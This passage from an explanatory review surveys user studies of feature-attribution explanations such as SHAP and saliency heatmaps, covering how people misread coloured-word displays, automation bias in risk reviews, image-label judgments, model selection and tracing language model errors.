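Readers can also misinterpret the display. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with each word in a randomly assigned shade of red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colour was the only information they had about importance.

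Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell, and they were higher for words with strong positive or negative meanings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words seem more important because they have a larger coloured area, and that people partly rely on their own view of which words matter. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

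The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people reading English reviews shaded according to integrated gradients. Only colour and word length had an influence in all three studies.

| Influence on ratings | English, random shades | German, random shades | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
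| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strength of the shade relative to the rest of the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |

None of these studies used SHAP scores, but SHAP scores for text often appear as coloured words. This display could lead readers to underestimate the importance of short words such as "not". The studies used only one colour, so they don't show whether people also misread displays that use a second colour for negative scores.

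The third study also tested two alternative displays. One put a bar chart next to the text, giving every word the same drawing area, and the effect of word length disappeared. The other kept the colours but used the ratings from the first study to darken words that people were likely to underrate and lighten those they were likely to overrate. With this adjustment, ratings no longer drifted over the session, although the drift was not statistically significant with ordinary colours in this study. The adjustment also made word length distort ratings in a different way. Neither display removed most of the other influences.

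Bar charts can mislead people if the scale changes from one explanation to the next. In the house-price study, the SHAP charts had long bars even when every feature had a small effect, and participants thought these features were highly influential. Eight participants who saw SHAP charts said the changing scale had misled them. Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale.

### Reported helpfulness

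People's ratings of whether an explanation helped can differ from how well they predict the model's output, though ratings are much easier to collect. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of participants with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the classifier worked. With 70% overlap, 40% agreed, although that group's predictions were close to chance. Ratings and accuracy were weakly to moderately correlated when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly unrelated otherwise.

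The house-price study found a similar mismatch in an earlier exercise about how features affected the network's output. The researchers asked 20 participants which of two homes had been harder to answer questions about. Fifteen said the first, but none of those fifteen had answered the questions about the second correctly.

In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) evaluated a tool that applies KernelSHAP to language model output, relying on reports of how helpful it was. Users decide which words to group into a single player. For each altered prompt, the tool requests ten answers and calculates the share that meets a condition, such as containing the word "no". With ten answers, this share has a standard error of up to 0.16, so some of the differences between scores may be noise.

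Ten people used CafGa to explain a model's answers on five kinds of task, including sentiment analysis and questions about long texts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the six with machine-learning experience rated its help in understanding the model at 5.8 on average, and the four novices rated it at 6.3. The novices found it harder to use, though, and rated its ease of use at 3.0.

Four experts then compared the participants' explanations with automatic ones and chose the most helpful. They preferred the participants' explanations 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's (the partition explainer in the shap library) 8%. This is some evidence that people prefer explanations whose players are meaningful phrases, but it comes from very few people. Boyle and colleagues did not test whether seeing the explanations helped anyone predict the model's answers.

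In one of their examples, GPT-4o mini advised a customer who won't eat raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. A user regrouped the words until the phrases containing these facts received high scores, then concluded that the model had reasoned correctly. People who can keep adjusting an explanation may stop when it matches what they already believe.

Boyle and colleagues try to guard against this by showing a fidelity score, based on deletion and insertion tests, that rose from 0.77 to 0.96 after the regrouping. But a higher score doesn't mean the user can predict the model's output. To test the user's conclusion, one could add a well-done steak to the menu, ask the user what the model will now recommend, and then run the model.

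## Whether the scores help people catch and correct errors

Someone can predict a model's output perfectly without knowing whether the output is right. Attributions might help people catch and correct errors in three ways. A fraud analyst could overrule a false alarm after seeing that it was based on an irrelevant detail. A manager could refuse to deploy a sentiment classifier that relies on the names of actors. A developer could trace a mistake to its cause and repair the model.

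Even a faithful attribution is only indirect evidence for these decisions, because it describes how the model reached an output, not whether the output is correct. A classifier that relies on an actor's name may still label a review correctly, and one that relies on "wonderful" may mislabel a sarcastic review.

### Comparing with the prediction alone

A model's prediction is useful in itself, so a study of what explanations add needs a group that sees only the prediction. If one group sees predictions with explanations and another sees neither, the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

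Chu, Roy and Andreas (*Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, 2020) included such a group in an experiment in which 1,058 crowdworkers guessed people's ages from photographs. Some participants also saw a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the model's prediction. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients, not SHAP.

| Shown with the photograph | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
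| The model's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and a heatmap from the same model | 8.0 |
| The guess and a heatmap from a faulty model | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random heatmap | 8.7 |

The guess alone (second row) reduces the error by 1.6 years. Adding the real heatmap brings the reduction to 2.0 years, but the extra 0.4 is not statistically significant. Without the second row, the full 2.0 years would seem to come from the heatmap. Participants who saw no heatmap but worked with a model that had a name and a face also had an average error of 8.0 years.

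The random heatmaps highlighted the edges of the picture rather than the face, which should have made people suspicious. But participants did not move significantly further from the model's guesses, and they rated the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones.

Overall accuracy can also hide a change in which errors people catch. Suppose that a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer accepts or reverses each prediction. (The numbers are illustrative.)

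| Shown to the reviewer | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions reversed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| Prediction and explanation | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

The explanation makes the reviewer more willing to accept the model's predictions, right or wrong. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the reviewer now catches fewer than half as many of the model's errors. Researchers call this over-reliance or automation bias, and they can detect it only by reporting results separately for right and wrong predictions.

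### Eight versions of SHAP in risk reviews

The most detailed test of how SHAP affects decisions is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai. It compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in what replaces a missing feature. The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews using five datasets, on maternal health, consumer credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud. The models were logistic regressions and boosted decision trees.

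For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and could look up the feature values. The explanation was a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences based on them, such as a note that an age of 70 is high. Participants judged whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. In a control condition, they saw no explanation.

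The table gives odds ratios for correct decisions, where the odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The first two columns compare each version with showing no explanation, and the last compares it with the average for all versions.

| Missing features replaced by | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
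| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform draws | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal draws | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Product of marginals | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional draws | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version significantly changed accuracy, but several raised confidence. If participants rated their confidence as strong in 40% of reviews without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 51%.

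The study's estimates are too imprecise to rule out real effects on accuracy. The published standard errors give 95% intervals for the odds ratio of about 0.53 to 1.09 for marginal draws and 0.82 to 1.74 for the product of marginals. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, these intervals would correspond to accuracies of 61% to 77% and 71% to 84%, respectively.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a severe risk of automation bias, but their evidence is indirect. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is worrying, but it doesn't show that participants accepted more of the model's wrong predictions. The main results combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. Participants made many more mistakes when the model's score was further from the truth, but those cases may have been harder for everyone.

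Approximation error may also explain some of the differences between versions. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained a neural network for each version to predict its Shapley values. For six of the versions, the network's top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run 80% to 90% of the time. The rate was only 63% for conditional draws and 53% for counterfactual cases, the two versions that raised confidence most. Participants may therefore have become more confident after seeing charts that often put the wrong feature first.

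No standard automated measure of explanation quality that the researchers checked was associated with higher ratings of clarity or confidence. The version based on zeros did best on a deletion test and the one based on a chosen range of outputs did best on an insertion test, yet participants found these two the most confusing. Confidence tended to be lower when explanations concentrated the credit on a few features, although designers often assume such explanations are easier to use. However, the chart always showed four features, so participants could see only part of this difference.

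Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. About half of the participants reported high familiarity with machine learning, but for every dataset most said they had no knowledge of its subject. The results therefore apply more to technically minded people reviewing unfamiliar subjects than to experts doing their own jobs.

All the data were tabular, which is a more important limit for text. The cases had between 6 and 54 features, each with a fixed meaning, while a document can have thousands of tokens whose meaning depends on their neighbours. Readers can also understand a document without the scores, but they can rarely understand a row of transaction data that way. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that results may differ for language and images.

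### Judging alerts with and without SHAP

An earlier study gives stronger evidence that SHAP makes little difference to people's accuracy, at least on a simple task. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked people to judge whether a model's positive predictions, or alerts, were correct. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates reviewed ten people whom a model had classified as earning over $50,000. For each person, the students saw five features and the model's confidence, judged whether the classification was correct, and then judged it again after seeing the SHAP values.

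Participants in a study by Weerts and colleagues were right 59% of the time before seeing the SHAP values and 61% afterwards. Most studies report only that such a difference isn't significant, which could just mean that the sample was too small. Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which indicated that the true difference was smaller than five percentage points. But the participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the SHAP values, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

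A second experiment avoided this problem by showing 57 participants, mostly graduate students, SHAP values for some alerts and not for others. The model used 13 features to predict whether secondary-school students would pass mathematics. Again, the SHAP values had no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that they halved or doubled the odds of a correct answer.

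SHAP changed the reasons participants gave and drew their attention to features they would otherwise have ignored, but it did not improve their decisions. For one student, 2 of 20 people mentioned the number of absences without SHAP, compared with 11 of 29 with SHAP. In the first experiment, some groups treated a counter-intuitive score as a reason to adjust the model's confidence up or down. But the feature values and the model's confidence remained the main evidence in participants' written accounts.

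### Accepting or rejecting image labels

People can recognise what is in a photograph, so they might make better use of an explanation of an image classifier. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to accept or reject a classifier's labels. The researchers tried SHAP in a pilot study but dropped it because its heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. The main study used GradCAM, which draws on the network's internal features, and extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's confidence.

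One comparison group saw only the label and the classifier's confidence. Another also saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture, independently of the classifier. A third saw three similar training images with the same label. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on general images from the ImageNet dataset and on images of dog breeds.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
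|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and the object finder | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The researchers chose the images so that two thirds of the labels were wrong, and half of those wrong labels came from images altered to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have been right 67% of the time, more often than any group was on dogs. People were significantly worse at judging dog breeds with extremal perturbation than with the classifier's confidence alone.

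Nguyen and colleagues then left out the altered images and reweighted the rest to match the ordinary datasets. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.8%.

People shown any of the three kinds of heatmap beat the automatic rule by roughly 6 to 8 points, even when the heatmap came from the object finder and contained no information about the classifier. Much of the benefit may therefore come from directing people's eyes to the object they have to identify, rather than from attribution. On dog breeds, the automatic rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse with or without heatmaps. Highlighting a dog's ears is little help to someone who doesn't know what the breed's ears look like.

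### Deciding whether a model is fit for use

Judging a whole model could be easier than judging one prediction, since a reviewer can look for the same fault in several cases. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 crowdworkers explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Participants had to choose the model that would be more accurate in practice. The New York model was always the correct answer, because the researchers measured accuracy on New York listings.

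Some participants saw SHAP values, and others saw the weights of simple linear models (ridge and lasso regressions). A control group saw random scores in the same bar chart format, which the researchers call a placebo explanation. This controls for effects that any chart might have, such as making people look longer or feel more certain.

| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 numeric features | Correct choices, sparse features added |
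|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

In the last column, SHAP is 19.5 points better than guessing but only 9.3 points better than the placebo. The placebo's random scores contain no information about the models, so something else on the screen must have helped. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants chose the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would have been right in six of the ten comparisons with sparse features and five of the ten without them.

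The remaining 9.3 points are a positive result for SHAP. The participants were novices comparing two models with a large difference between them, and most people understand the features used, such as the number of bedrooms. On the 19 numeric features, the advantage over the placebo shrank to 3.1 points. The comparison with ridge and lasso is less informative, because in those groups the linear model was itself the model being explained.

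In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, the classifier's labels and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The heatmaps came from three gradient-based methods, not from SHAP. The table shows the median ratings for a sound classifier, one that had learned to rely on the background, and one trained on wrong labels.

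| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, but most said they had based this on its predictions. For the classifier that relied on the background, most noticed that the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended it. With two of the three methods, its median rating was two points lower than the sound classifier's, so the heatmaps may have helped. However, every participant saw heatmaps, so the heatmaps' effect can't be separated from that of the labels.

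Adebayo and colleagues tested KernelSHAP by computation instead of with people. They trained a network on images of birds against a sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The network then classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background as a shortcut. KernelSHAP gave the background considerable credit. It scored 0.78 on one measure of similarity to the correct heatmap, the lowest of 15 methods but far above random heatmaps, which scored almost zero. A method can therefore detect a fault that people who look at heatmaps don't reliably act on.

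### Explaining errors that people already know about

Once someone knows that a prediction is wrong, an attribution might still help them see why. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested this with 150 crowdworkers. Participants saw a photograph and its correct label, were told that a classifier had mislabeled it, and tried to pick the classifier's label from five options. Some also saw five heatmaps, produced by GradCAM, SmoothGrad and three settings of extremal perturbation, but none produced by SHAP.

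The heatmaps made people worse at the task. In the first experiment, 73% of answers were correct with heatmaps and 81% without. The two groups had seen different images, so Shen and Huang ran a second experiment with the same 200 images in both conditions and different participants in each. This time 63% of answers were correct with heatmaps and 73% without.

The effect depended on the kind of error. When the classifier had mislabelled an object as something similar-looking, accuracy fell from 84% to 66%. People can often guess such a mistake from the picture alone, and the heatmaps may have led them away from the obvious answer. When the classifier had labelled the wrong object in a picture with several, accuracy rose slightly, from 71% to 74%, but this could have been chance. A heatmap shows which parts of the picture influenced the classifier, which is useful for deciding between a dog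 and the sofa it is sitting on but doesn't help much in deciding between two breeds of dog.

An error may also come from outside the input, such as from wrong labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues trained one network with the labels of 10% of its training images flipped and another with the correct labels, then compared the two networks' heatmaps for those images. The heatmaps were very similar for every method they tested, including KernelSHAP, so they would be little help to someone searching for mislabelled images.

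### Tracing a language model's mistakes

Developers debugging a language model usually start with a long prompt and an answer that goes wrong. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 926 such failures from two small models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The four benchmarks used test following instructions, solving mathematics problems, writing code and completing long tasks with software tools.

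The researchers first find the token where the answer goes wrong, using four other language models to generate candidates that human annotators then check. Next, they look for a replacement token that would lead to a correct answer. Finally, they explain the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens, which is the log-odds of the wrong token against the right one.

SHAP could use the same difference as its value function, but Tan and colleagues use AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for transformers. AttnLRP scores every token in one backward pass. The tool-use prompts averaged 12,374 tokens, so sampling Shapley values with 100 random orders would take about 1.2 million model calls for each failure. However, AttnLRP doesn't average over altered prompts, and it requires access to the model's weights.

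In one example, the smaller model was told to write a travel itinerary without commas but used one anyway. The heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not made the comma less likely, although it did in the 4-billion-parameter model. Giving too little weight to a relevant token was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

Most failures never reached this stage of the analysis.

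| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share suitable for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| Tool use | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| Code | 270 | 19.6% |

On every benchmark except code, the main reason for excluding a failure was that no single replacement token would correct the answer. The method therefore favours simple failures, in which one wrong choice leads to the rest, and leaves out those that build up over several steps. Tan and colleagues suggest studying the latter in future work.

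The heatmap gave a visible clue in 34 of 57 suitable failures in instructions, mathematics and code. Tracing relevance between the model's layers explained some of the other 23, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. If the same proportion held for all suitable failures on these benchmarks, heatmaps would account for about one in seven of all failures. This estimate is rough because the published percentages imply more than twice as many suitable failures as these 57.

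Whether a heatmap offers a clue is also partly a matter of judgement. Two annotators decided whether each heatmap explained the failure, and at first they agreed on only 71% of the instruction failures, 50% of the mathematics failures and 47% of the code failures. Agreement on code rose to 88% after they discussed their definitions. They didn't judge any placebo heatmaps made from random scores, so the results don't show how often they would have found a convincing explanation in one.

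Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the instruction failures. Larger models usually preferred the right token, and when they did, the prompt's tokens counted more strongly against the wrong one. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But the scores are meant to divide up the preference between the two tokens, so when that preference reverses, their total has to shift in the same direction. It is more informative that the words of the instruction did not count against the wrong token in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones.

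### From a diagnosis to a repair

To check whether the highlighted tokens mattered, Tan and colleagues masked them in order of their scores in 60 failures. This made the model prefer a different next token in every case, after they masked an average of 1.7 tokens. When they used scores from plain gradients instead, they had to mask an average of 3.7 tokens, and masking failed to change the model's preference in a few cases.

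The researchers call this a fix, but the test counts any change away from the wrong token, whether or not the new token is right or the finished answer is correct. Masking part of a prompt can also remove information that the task requires. The researchers suggest using the scores to rewrite prompts, monitor training and give more weight to important tokens when training a model on preferences. The masking test doesn't show that any of these uses would reduce a model's mistakes.

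Fixing an error also requires finding its cause, and Shapley values can give the highest scores to the wrong words. In the earlier example of a planted marker, the marker determined the output but could rank below "not" and "good". A developer who started with the largest scores would then first investigate two words that did not determine the output.

Adebayo and colleagues note that some researchers try to repair models by adding a penalty during training for relying on an unwanted feature. This can fail, as it did in the census experiment by Frye and colleagues, where such a penalty removed the marginal score for sex but left nearly all the decisions unchanged.

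The best test of a repair is therefore how the model behaves on inputs that were not used to find the fault. For a sentiment classifier that relied on actors' names, a developer could swap the names in a few hundred new reviews and count how many predictions the swap changes, both before and after the repair. The developer would also need to check accuracy on ordinary reviews, in case removing one bad cue has made the classifier rely on another.
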